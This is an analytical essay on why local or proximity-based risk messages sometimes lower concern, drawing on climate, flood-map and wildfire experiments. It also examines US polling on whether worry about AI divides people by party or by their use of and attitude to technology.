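Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed the same trial by ideology, using 51,224 people from 60 countries. They counted people as liberal or conservative according to which side of their own country's midpoint they fell on. Compared with the control group, the near exercise had these effects:

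| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Rose | Rose |
| Support for climate policy | Rose | No significant change |
| Trees planted | Fell | Fell |

The rise in belief among conservatives is direct evidence against a backfire on that measure. The exercise's effect also did not differ significantly with ideology. But with about 8,500 people in the near exercise and control groups combined, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 standard deviations, or 3 points, or more, which is larger than the exercise's average effect. If the exercise had raised belief by 3 points among liberals and 1.5 among conservatives, the trial would probably have missed the difference.

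The near exercise significantly raised policy support among liberals but not among conservatives, but this doesn't show that politics changed its effect. Suppose it raised liberals' support by 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.6 either way, and conservatives' support by 1.2 points, with a margin of 1.7. Only the increase among liberals is significant, because its range (0.4 to 3.6) excludes zero, while the range for conservatives (−0.5 to 2.9) includes it. But the difference between the two increases is only 0.8 points, with a margin of about 2.3, so the two groups may well have responded identically.

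Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues tested the difference directly and found no significant interaction for the near exercise. Hart and Nisbet's discussion contrasts a significant fall after the distant story with no change after the local one, but that contrast alone does not show that the two stories had different effects.

The only significant interaction for policy support came from an exercise that presented facts about climate change in a gloomy, frightening style. It lowered conservatives' support compared with the control group. This result could be a false positive, because even if none of the 11 exercises had affected the two sides differently, there would be about a 43 percent chance of at least one significant interaction, assuming independent tests.

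Three of the other exercises also brought climate change closer to participants. One asked them to write a letter from themselves in 2030, another asked them to write to a child they were close to, and a third described climate change as a threat to their nation's way of life and called it patriotic to protect the environment. All three raised belief among both liberals and conservatives, and the two letters also raised policy support in both groups. The exercises did more than reduce distance, so nearness may not have caused the gains. But each made the threat seem closer to conservatives, and on average their belief rose instead of falling.

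### What the global averages could hide

The conservatives in this trial were quite different from American Republicans. In the control group, their belief in climate change averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 81 for liberals. Many largely accepted climate science, so they had no group position to defend against it. If messages backfired only in countries where climate change strongly marks political identity, the effect might not show up in the average across all countries.

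The United States supplied about 7,900 of the 59,440 participants, or 13 percent. They were divided among 12 conditions, which left about 660 Americans in the near exercise and a similar number in the control group. Even a separate analysis of those Americans could reliably detect only an ideological difference of at least about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would reveal a large backfire among conservatives but could miss a small one.

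Excluding participants may also have hidden some resistance. Almost 84,000 people completed the study, and the researchers removed those who failed attention checks or a practice round of the tree-planting task. One of the checks and the practice round came after the message. If a message irritated some sceptics and they stopped paying attention, removing them would make conservatives look more receptive than they are. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but an experiment designed to look for backfire should keep such people in the analysis.

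### Why people planted fewer trees

The trial's most awkward result for supporters of proximity messages is that the near exercise reduced tree planting, among liberals as well as conservatives. At the end of the survey, participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree per completed page, up to eight, and told participants that planting trees was one of the best ways to fight climate change.

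Vlasceanu and colleagues think that time explains at least part of this. People set aside limited time for a survey, and the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest. Someone who has just spent several minutes writing about floods in her town may have less patience for a page of numbers than someone who has read a short passage of Dickens. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the near exercise planted fewer trees.

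When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five other exercises appeared to increase planting, but some of the reductions remained. This adjustment is less reliable than random assignment because participants partly chose how long to spend. For example, a slow writer may also be slow at searching for numbers and give up sooner.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also raise the possibility that the near exercise made the problem seem so large that planting a tree felt pointless. If so, people could become more convinced of the danger and do less about it.

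Politics may account for some of the fall among conservatives. In the control group, conservatives planted as many trees as liberals, about five each. But six of the 11 exercises reduced conservatives' planting more than liberals', and adjusting for time did not remove the difference. The main text doesn't list the six, so the near exercise may not be among them. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives are less willing to do something good for the environment when they see it as a solution to climate change. That would be resistance to the remedy, even among people whose belief in the problem had risen.

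Liberals also planted fewer trees, which politics can't easily explain, since the message suited their views and they became more supportive of climate policy after it. A control group that spent as long writing about an unrelated subject would show how much of the drop in planting was due to the time the writing took. Asking for a donation instead of a tedious task would also help, because donating takes only a few seconds.

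## Near messages that lower concern for other reasons

Liberals in the 63-country trial planted fewer trees after the near exercise, which politics doesn't easily explain. Politics explains a set of experiments with flood maps even less well. People in those experiments became less worried after seeing where rising seas would flood their own area, and this wasn't limited to climate sceptics.

### Maps of the reader's own neighbourhood

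San Francisco Bay Area residents became less concerned about sea-level rise after seeing a map of projected flooding in their zip code, according to *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on a study published in 2019 by the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and two colleagues. Governments and campaign groups publish maps of future flooding because they expect people to care more once they see water on familiar streets. The researchers showed a map to a random selection of the 2,201 participants and no map to the others. The fall in concern came mainly from people who already accepted climate science. It was smaller in zip codes that face extreme flooding, but many people whose zip code would flood to some extent still became less concerned.

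A zip code can contain thousands of homes, so someone could see flooding on the map and still expect her own house to stay dry. Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues, in *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, describe a 2024 study that removed this ambiguity. Its participants lived near the edge of the land projected to flood by 2100, in the Bay Area and in parts of Virginia, New Jersey and Florida. Half saw an aerial map with their own house marked, and half saw no map. Everyone then rated how much sea-level rise would harm them personally on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal".

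Separately, the researchers told some people in the Bay Area how much longer commutes would take when rising seas affected the roads. The increase was as much as 20 minutes in some neighbourhoods. The table shows the effect of each kind of information on perceived harm, relative to not receiving it.

| | Change in points | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Map, home just outside the flood zone | −0.50 | −0.58 |
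| Map, home inside the flood zone | −0.33 | −0.37 |
| Longer commutes | +0.23 | +0.22 |

The map therefore backfired even among people who could see their own house under water. This result is less certain than the others. Its p-value of 0.03 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true fall in concern could be anything from almost nothing to more than 0.6 points. The margin is also too wide to show whether concern fell further outside the flood zone than inside it.

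In a 2026 blog post, *Do Sea‑Level Rise Maps Backfire?*, Ferrer-Lozano, Loo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 680 Californians and found that the map lowered perceived harm by 0.25 points. In the Bay Area, then, the map reduced concern by about as much as the commute information raised it. They also point out that only about 3 percent of invited households took part in the survey, so the participants may not be typical of people on the coast.

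Mildenberger says in Coast Reporter's *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change?* that concern fell in all four places, whatever people thought about climate science. Americans' views on climate science overlap heavily with their party, so this is evidence against a large partisan difference in the drop, though not a direct test. With 1,243 people in total, the study could reliably detect a difference between two equally large parties only if it was at least about 0.3 standard deviations.

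Identity-protective cognition should produce the largest fall in concern among people whose group doubts climate change, but the 2019 study found the reverse. Part of the reason may be that a sceptic who already answers "not at all" can't give a lower answer. That doesn't explain, though, why people who accept climate science became less worried.

Solution aversion doesn't explain these results well either. The maps showed flooding and proposed no remedy. People inside the flood zone who saw a map became more supportive of increased flood insurance, and the 2019 maps did not reduce people's willingness to pay for adaptation. If people had doubted the threat to avoid paying for the remedy, their support should have fallen too.

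The commute result is a problem for both identity-protective cognition and solution aversion. The commute message described the same rising seas, in the same area, around the same date. Readers who were defending their group's position or trying to avoid a tax would have had much the same motive to reject it, yet people became more concerned.

These maps showed a threat that was near in place but distant in time. A 50-year-old can believe that her street will flood in 2100 and still reasonably answer that it won't harm her much. The researchers also didn't show anyone a map of a distant coast for comparison. The experiments therefore show that a local map can lower concern, but not that it does so because it is local.

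### A Florida map that divided the parties

Maps can also produce the partisan response that critics of proximity messages describe. Palm and Bolsen, in *‘Sea-level rise won’t affect my house’*, report a 2018 survey of more than 1,000 people in flood-prone parts of South Florida. Half saw a map of the flooding that a strong hurricane could cause in their own city in 15 years, detailed enough for them to pick out their block. Those who saw the map were less likely than the others to believe that climate change was happening, and Republicans reacted most negatively.

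Palm and Bolsen suggest that Republicans may have been defending their party's position or may not have found the map credible, but the results don't show which.

The map did not, however, change people's beliefs about whether their own homes might flood, and most homeowners of every political affiliation denied that rising seas threatened their property values. Party may therefore affect people's answers about their own homes much less than their answers about climate change.

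Palm and Bolsen suspect that homeowners had a financial motive for denying the risk. Someone whose savings are tied up in a house has a reason to doubt that it will lose value, regardless of what her friends believe or what remedy the government proposes. This is motivated reasoning, but it is neither identity-protective cognition nor solution aversion. It should affect owners much more than renters.

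### People who expected worse

A map can reassure people who had imagined something worse. Suppose a woman has heard for years that the sea will submerge her town, and then sees a map on which the water stops two streets from her house. She worries less because she has learned something. If the map is right, she has corrected her level of concern, even though an experimenter would record the drop as a backfire.

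Reassurance should depend on what people expected and what the map shows them. Party should matter only if members of one party expected worse than members of the other. In that case, concern would fall among the people who took climate change most seriously, whereas identity-protective cognition predicts that it would fall among those who took it least seriously.

*Charting the Course* (Bakkensen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found something close to this pattern in Vietnam. The researchers asked more than 7,000 people whether they were likely to leave their province permanently. Some first read that rising seas would flood the homes of 21 million people by 2050, and others read the same text with a map of the affected areas.

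| Likely to leave | No information | Text only | Text and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in areas at risk | 7.1% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| People elsewhere | 7.4% | 14.0% | 11.1% |

Adding the map made people in danger more willing to move and seems to have calmed some of those who were safe. It didn't backfire in either group, since both figures in the last column are higher than those for people who received no information.

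Reassurance explains the American results less well, because concern also fell inside the flood zone. It could have lowered concern there only if people had expected the flooding to be deeper, wider or sooner than the map suggested. People who accept climate science probably expected the worst flooding, which would explain why the 2019 drop came mainly from them. The design of the maps may also have contributed. Andrew Pershing of Climate Central, a group that publishes flood maps, told Coast Reporter that light blue shading could make the water look shallow and harmless.

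Mildenberger's own explanation is that the maps focus attention on the flooding of private property, which is only a small part of the problem. A resident who had been vaguely worried about roads, jobs and public services might look at the map, think only about her home, and conclude that she will be fine. The commute information would have reminded her of one of the other harms.

But most people in the 2019 study already believed that sea-level rise wouldn't harm them personally, so reassurance would have had to lower concern mainly among the worried minority. Researchers could check this by asking people how much flooding they expect before showing them the map.

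### Doubts about the map itself

A specific claim is easier to check against experience than a vague one. Someone who has lived on a street for 30 years without seeing a flood may accept that seas are rising but think a picture of her house under water is absurd.

Her concern will fall only if the map also makes her think that other warnings about rising seas are exaggerated. This could happen to a Democrat as easily as to a Republican. It should stop when the claim is more modest or the evidence for it is better, whereas someone protecting their standing in a group would still have a reason to resist the improved claim.

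Ferrer-Lozano and colleagues found that 19 percent of respondents considered the map not very credible or not at all credible. If those people alone had caused the Californian fall of 0.25 points, their average would have had to drop by about 1.3 points. The average Californian who saw no map was only about 1.6 points above the bottom of the scale, so disbelief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Vietnam, Bakkensen and colleagues told some participants that a government official disagreed with the flood projection, and this did not significantly change the information's effect.

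### Fear and resentment

Psychologists have found that people respond better to frightening messages when they believe they can do something about the danger. When a threat seems severe and nothing seems likely to help, people may instead try to control their fear by denying the threat or refusing to think about it. If so, the people most exposed to the danger and least able to protect themselves should react worst, whatever their politics.

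Byerly Flint, Champ and colleagues (2022), in *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases*, found such a pattern in Ashland, Oregon. The local fire department sent 5,785 homeowners postcards that gave their property's wildfire risk and directed them to a webpage about it. Half the postcards had a photograph of a burning house on the front and half had an aerial view of the area.

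Of the homeowners who received the burning-house message, 18.8 percent visited their webpage, compared with 19.7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also surveyed wildfire professionals, 83 percent of whom expected the burning house to engage more people.

The average hid a difference between homeowners with low and high risk scores. The researchers' model implies that the photograph of a burning house raised visits by about 9 percentage points among owners with a risk score of zero. In the model, this effect fell by 2.2 percentage points for every 100 points on the risk scale, which ran to 1,000, so the photograph reduced visits among owners who scored above about 410.

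Byerly Flint and colleagues think owners of high-risk homes may have felt helpless. A homeowner can't move a steep hillside or cut down a neighbour's trees, and a new roof may cost more than she can afford. However, the experiment measured visits to a webpage, not concern, and every homeowner received a postcard. The frightening version drew fewer visits from people at high risk, but the experiment doesn't show that it left them less worried than no postcard would have.

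Avoidance doesn't explain the effect of the flood maps very well. In the 2019 study, the maps lowered concern less among people facing extreme projected flooding, who had the most to fear.

Offering an effective but unpopular remedy, such as a new property tax to pay for clearing the surrounding forest, should reduce avoidance but increase solution aversion.

Readers may also resent a message because they feel manipulated. Byerly Flint and colleagues mention that some homeowners might have dismissed the postcard as "fear mongering", and one of the professionals warned that people could see the photograph as "a scare tactic". But the researchers didn't ask homeowners whether they felt manipulated, so this is only a possible explanation. It also doesn't explain why the photograph seemed to attract owners at low risk.

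If concern falls because readers resent being pressured, an emotional message should do worse than a plain one with the same facts, even among readers who share its aims. A reader protecting her group's position would resist the plain version too. A flood map puts much less pressure on the reader than a photograph of a burning house, so resentment seems an unlikely reason for the fall in concern that Mildenberger and his colleagues found.

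### An email about bushfires

Nurit Nobel and Michael Hiscox had more success with a local message in an Australian field experiment, reported in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*. In December 2023, just before the bushfire season, a bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in fire-prone parts of New South Wales. The subject line and header named the customer's suburb in half the emails and were generic in the other half.

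Of the customers who received the local version, 0.96 percent clicked through to further advice, compared with 0.48 percent of the others. The odds of clicking were about twice as high (plausible range 1.3 to 3.2 times), but that is only about five extra clicks per thousand emails. Both emails mentioned the customer's suburb in the body, so the experiment tested a more prominent local cue and did not compare a near threat with a distant one. Nobel and Hiscox measured clicks, not concern, and they acknowledge that clicking a link is not the same as protecting a house.

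The emails recommended clearing leaves from gutters, keeping the lawn short and removing anything flammable. These are cheap, private measures that few people would oppose on principle, so the result fits solution aversion. It also fits the idea that fear is less likely to lead to avoidance when people know what to do. But both groups received the same advice, so the experiment didn't test either explanation.

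### Telling the explanations apart

A survey that records only party and level of concern can't distinguish between these explanations. For each one, the table lists an observation that would point to it.

| Explanation | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Identity-protective cognition | Concern falls among people who would lose standing in their group by accepting the threat |
| Solution aversion | Concern falls when the message proposes a disliked remedy, but not when it proposes a welcome one |
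| Reassurance | Concern falls among people who had expected more harm than the message describes |
| Implausibility | Concern falls among people of any party who find the claim hard to believe, and stops falling when the evidence is better |
| Fear without a means of acting | Concern falls most among exposed people with few options, and recovers when the message offers an effective remedy, even an unpopular one |
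| Perceived manipulation | Concern falls after an emotional version but not after a plain version with the same facts |
| Financial interest | Concern falls among homeowners but not among renters |

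## Whether AI risk divides people by party or by attitude to technology

Dismissing a warning about AI would protect the standing of the estate agent in the earlier example only if her neighbours treated an opinion on AI as a sign of which side someone was on. A poll can't measure that directly, but it can show whether the parties disagree and whether the disagreement is stable. The results depend heavily on the question asked, because someone can think AI is dangerous and still trust the companies that make it, or distrust them and still oppose new rules.

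### How worried each party is

Since 2021, pollsters at Pew Research Center (2026) have asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited.

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by about 15 percentage points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025 the parties were equally worried, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin, also reports almost no difference between the parties in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. Nearly half of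 each party chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale of how risky AI will be for society.

Democrats became the more worried party during 2026. In the first half of the year the gap between the parties was small, both in two University of Pennsylvania surveys (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and in a YouGov poll (2026). It was much larger in three autumn polls, one by YouGov (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026), one by the Associated Press and the research group NORC (reported in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and one for ABC News and The Washington Post (reported in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

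| When | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More concerned than excited | 31% | about 45% |
| 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| October 2025 | High risk for society | 49% | 47% |
| February–March 2026 | Negative effect on the US over ten years | 45% | 38% |
| May–June 2026 | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
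| June–July 2026 | Negative effect on the US over ten years | 41% | 36% |
| September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| October 2026 | Developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| October 2026 | Bad for society | 63% | 47% |

Most of these rows come from different questions, so they don't form a single trend. The pollsters also define the parties differently. Anderson and Bishop count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which usually makes the parties look more alike, while YouGov lists independents separately. The two questions about speed are the most comparable, and on those the gap between the parties grew from 5 points around the start of June to about 25 in October. Different pollsters asked them, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

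Between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar, concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties. This looks like the parallel updating that Coppock describes. The parties diverged only afterwards, when Republicans' concern fell by 9 points and Democrats' rose by 5.

That history fits poorly with the idea that people's worldviews determined how worried they were about AI. Kahan's theory implies that people who oppose regulating markets, who are more often Republicans, should doubt the dangers of a profitable technology, yet Republicans were at first the more worried party. Party is only a rough measure of worldview, so the theory could still be right about individuals. But a belief that had marked membership of a party for years would be unlikely to shift so quickly from one party to the other.

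The partisan gap also varies with the harm. In the ABC News poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and that it would hack secure computer systems. The parties disagreed much more about economic inequality, which 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans considered a high risk. Americans disagreed about inequality along party lines before AI became an issue, so they may be applying an old opinion to a new cause. Forty percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

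The Annenberg survey in June and July found a party gap of 21 points on whether AI would harm the environment, but only 9 points on both privacy and children's safety online. Even the environmental gap may be modest by American standards. In a 2025 poll described in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, the parties were 13 points apart on AI's environmental impact, a smaller gap than for any other industry in the poll.

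For someone like the estate agent, the size of the gap matters less than how many people on her own side share her worry. If the Republicans in her town resembled those in the October poll, about half would agree with her that AI was developing too fast, so she would risk very little by saying it. Fewer might agree if she warned of human extinction, since only a quarter of Republicans see a high risk of it, but a Democrat who gave the same warning would also be in a minority of her own party.

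### Trust in companies and officials

The parties have reversed positions more completely on whom they trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares the shares of people with little or no confidence in two kinds of institution.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
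| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |

The White House changed hands between the two surveys, and each party now has more confidence in the government when its own side runs it. This could be party loyalty, but it could also be a fair judgement, because different officials regulate differently. Anderson and Bishop found that Democrats' distrust didn't extend to regulators in general. In March 2025, 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54 percent trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

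Researchers at Rutgers University found the same reversal in people's confidence that AI itself will act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident. By August 2026, the share had fallen to 44 percent among Democrats and risen to 56 percent among Republicans, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Overall confidence barely changed because these shifts offset each other.

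Attitudes to the companies are less uniform. In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026, and that Nvidia, Meta and X had also become relatively more popular with Republicans. For Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, the gap was only 1 point, although President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products earlier that year. Americans therefore don't seem to associate all AI companies with the same party.

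These figures are more relevant to honest distrust than to identity. A Republican who thinks OpenAI behaves responsibly has a reason to doubt a warning about its products, regardless of what his friends would think of him for believing it. He might take the same warning more seriously if it came from the company itself.

### Whether the government should do more

Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, though the majority is larger among Democrats. In the Annenberg surveys, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said in June and July 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount.

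Some of that gap may reflect opinions of the government rather than of AI. Saying that the government has done too little is a criticism of the Trump administration, which Democrats are more willing to make. The Rutgers researchers asked whether AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks or minimally regulated to promote innovation, and 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans preferred strict regulation. Unlike Annenberg, they surveyed online volunteers, so the wording may not fully explain why their gap was 5 points and Annenberg's was 22.

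Naming politicians produces a far bigger gap. The first Annenberg survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump beat in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on AI regulation. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said better, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. This 65-point gap doesn't prove that AI has become a partisan subject, because the question is mostly about the two politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that the gap on AI was the smallest among eight policy areas. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Twenty-four percent of people thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, more than on any other issue.

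### What politicians have been telling their supporters

A belief can become a sign of party membership only if people know what their party thinks. On AI, elite cues have often conflicted, especially among Republicans.

Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and opposes slowing its development, partly because he fears China would gain an advantage. In September 2026 he rejected calls for guardrails. Later that month he met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. A Republican could infer from his rejection of guardrails that AI is safe, or from the accord that it needs oversight.

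Other Republicans have been openly hostile to the industry. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is a prominent critic, and Tech Brew describes a growing split between the party's populists and its allies in Silicon Valley. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI.

Some of this division exists among Republican voters. In the October poll for ABC News, 80 percent of Republicans who identified as MAGA supporters approved of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so roughly two thirds of the party approved. Yet 54 percent of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. At least a fifth of Republicans must have held both opinions, which suggests that many people can back Trump without sharing his view of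 regulation.

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, are a more demanding test because Trump strongly supports building them. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, so a change in who took part can't explain much of the rise. Despite Trump's support for data centres, opposition grew at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats. The survey didn't test the effect of messages about near threats, and someone can oppose a noisy building without fearing AI. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans automatically resist concern about AI when it comes close to home.

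Democrats made the issue more partisan in the November 2026 elections, when they won control of Congress. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that voters' opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. After the elections, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the party's progressive caucus, called for protecting Americans' jobs and lives from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised tech companies a flood of subpoenas.

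Campaign spending followed party lines less closely. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First spent more than $63 million to promote stricter regulation, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million to promote lighter rules. One of their most expensive fights was over a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First supported the candidate who wrote the state's AI law and Leading the Future helped defeat him. Leading the Future backed both Democrats and Republicans. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, but many were running in safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

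Before the election, voters did not clearly trust either party more on AI. In March 2026, 33 percent of registered voters told NBC News that both parties were inadequate on AI policy, and another 24 percent saw little difference between them, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small lead. Democrats led 26 to 19 percent in the ABC News poll in October, but 49 percent trusted neither party.

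This could change if Democratic leaders keep campaigning against the AI industry. Republicans may then start to hear any warning about AI as a Democratic one. Those who agreed with it would risk disapproval from other Republicans, which they didn't in 2025. That would matter most for warnings from activists and politicians, and less for a warning from a Republican governor about a chatbot that children use.

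None of these polls can show that politicians caused the gap to widen. Trump's September remarks came at about the same time as the larger gaps, but so did news of AI-enabled hacking and growing anger about data centres. Separating these causes would require a party-cue experiment on AI, like the earlier ones on oil drilling and an energy law. The energy-law result suggests that party labels would change support for an AI policy, but they might not change belief in the danger. The Annenberg question about Harris and Trump can't replace such an experiment, because everyone who answered it saw both names.

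### What happened with nanotechnology

People can divide over a technology before politicians tell them what to think. This happened in the nanotechnology experiment mentioned earlier, which Kahan and four colleagues published in 2009. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some of the American participants read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, and others didn't.

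Among people who didn't read the balanced account of risks and benefits, those with different worldviews held similar opinions. Among those who read it, hierarchical individualists tended to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while egalitarian communitarians tended to think the opposite. The account polarized readers, but it didn't backfire, because the text was balanced and gave them no position to move away from. Readers all had the same information, and they seem to have given more weight to the half that suited their view of industry and authority.

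A communicator therefore can't assume that Americans will respond alike to a new kind of AI risk just because their politicians haven't discussed it yet. Early polls may also be a poor guide to how divisive a subject will become, since the groups in Kahan's experiment would have looked united before they were given something to read.

The nanotechnology experiment is a poorer guide to how people respond to AI in general, because it tested how people react when they first learn about a technology, and most Americans are past that stage with AI. In early 2026, 78 percent told Annenberg that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and about half of adults were using chatbots. If AI had followed the same pattern as nanotechnology, the parties should have moved apart as soon as AI became widely known. Instead they became equally worried by 2025 and divided later. However, Kahan measured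 worldview and these pollsters recorded party, so people with opposing worldviews may have moved apart within each party without the party averages showing it.

The participants also read about benefits and risks together, so they could choose which to give more weight. A reader who likes technology can reject a message that presents only a threat, or accept some of it, but the message gives her no benefits to be impressed by.

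Kahan's group tested the belief that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it, since earlier polls had found that people who knew something about it were more favourable. The experiment did not support this belief, because information made some readers less favourable. People who already liked new technology had probably been more inclined to read about nanotechnology. The same problem arises with people who use AI, who may have liked new technology before they started using it.

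### How well tech attitudes predict concern

People's general feelings about technology may predict their reaction to a warning better than their party does. The second Annenberg survey allows a rough comparison. It classified people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as non-users if they hadn't used it at all.

| June–July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Non-users | Heavy users |
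|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative effect on the US overall | 41% | 36% | 54% | 29% |
| Negative effect on jobs | 66% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Negative effect on privacy | 74% | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| Negative effect on children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 66% | 55% |
| Negative effect on the environment | 58% | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 71% | 63% |

In their views on the overall effect of AI, non-users and heavy users differed by 25 points and the parties by only 5. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of use because it leaves out light users, but heavy users still differed from everyone else by about 15 points, three times the party gap. The size of the effect of use is uncertain, because in the earlier survey non-users and heavy users differed by 12 points and the parties by 7.

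How much people use AI often predicts very little about which harms they expect from it. Heavy users were as likely as non-users to expect AI to damage jobs and privacy, whereas Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to expect damage to jobs. Party also predicted opinions about regulation better than use did. A campaigner who warns that AI will take local jobs therefore has no reason to think that daily users will find the warning less believable than non-users do.

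Rutgers' figures suggest that people can use AI regularly and still worry about it. Forty-eight percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. Younger adults show the same combination. Gottfried and colleagues found that people under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48 percent of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over.

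Trust in science predicts whether people expect benefits from AI better than it predicts whether they see risks. Eom and colleagues divided people by how much authority they thought science should have. Thirty-seven percent of the group with the most trust in science expected large benefits from AI for society, compared with 18 percent of the group with the least. The gap on risk was smaller, with 48 percent of the high-trust group and 53 percent of the low-trust group saying AI was very risky for society.

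*Appendix C* of a January 2019 report by GovAI, a research centre, compares party with technical experience in a survey of 2,000 Americans, holding other characteristics constant. People with programming or computer science experience supported developing AI more than those without, by 0.30 standard deviations. Democrats supported it more than Republicans, by 0.20. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so it's unclear from the survey which mattered more. Judging from the published statistics, party, experience, age, sex, income and the other characteristics together accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in support. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released, and it measured support for developing AI rather than concern about its dangers.

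A person's outlook on AI predicts their opinion about rules more strongly than their party does. In Annenberg's first survey, 83 percent of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive one. This 40-point gap is larger than the 24-point gap between the parties, although it compares two extremes. It is also unsurprising, since people who fear a technology usually want the government to control it.

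Outside the United States, concern about AI is also related to familiarity with technology. Across 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that such concern was particularly common among older people, women, people with less education and those who used the internet less often. Americans were among the most concerned, at about half, but Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were about equally concerned, which American party cues can't explain.

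### An identity or only an opinion

People who like technology will defend their opinion of AI as part of their identity only if they think of themselves as a group and would lose something by disagreeing with it. If a programmer at an AI start-up tells her colleagues that their product could cause a catastrophe, she may risk her friendships and career, much as the estate agent would by worrying about the climate. An illustrator who campaigns against AI-generated art might find it equally hard to admit that some of the danger is exaggerated.

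Most heavy users are probably not in that position. In the second Annenberg survey, 29 percent of them expected AI to affect the country negatively and 29 percent positively. With opinion split so evenly, heavy users can't be under group pressure to give one answer. For most of them, using AI is a habit that has given them some evidence about it.

That evidence could make people either more or less worried about AI. A woman who has used a chatbot every day for a year without trouble has some reason to think it is fairly safe, but she also knows how much of her job it can do. People who were already optimistic are also more likely to have started using AI. A survey that records use and outlook at the same time can't show whether using AI changed people's outlook or their outlook led them to use it.

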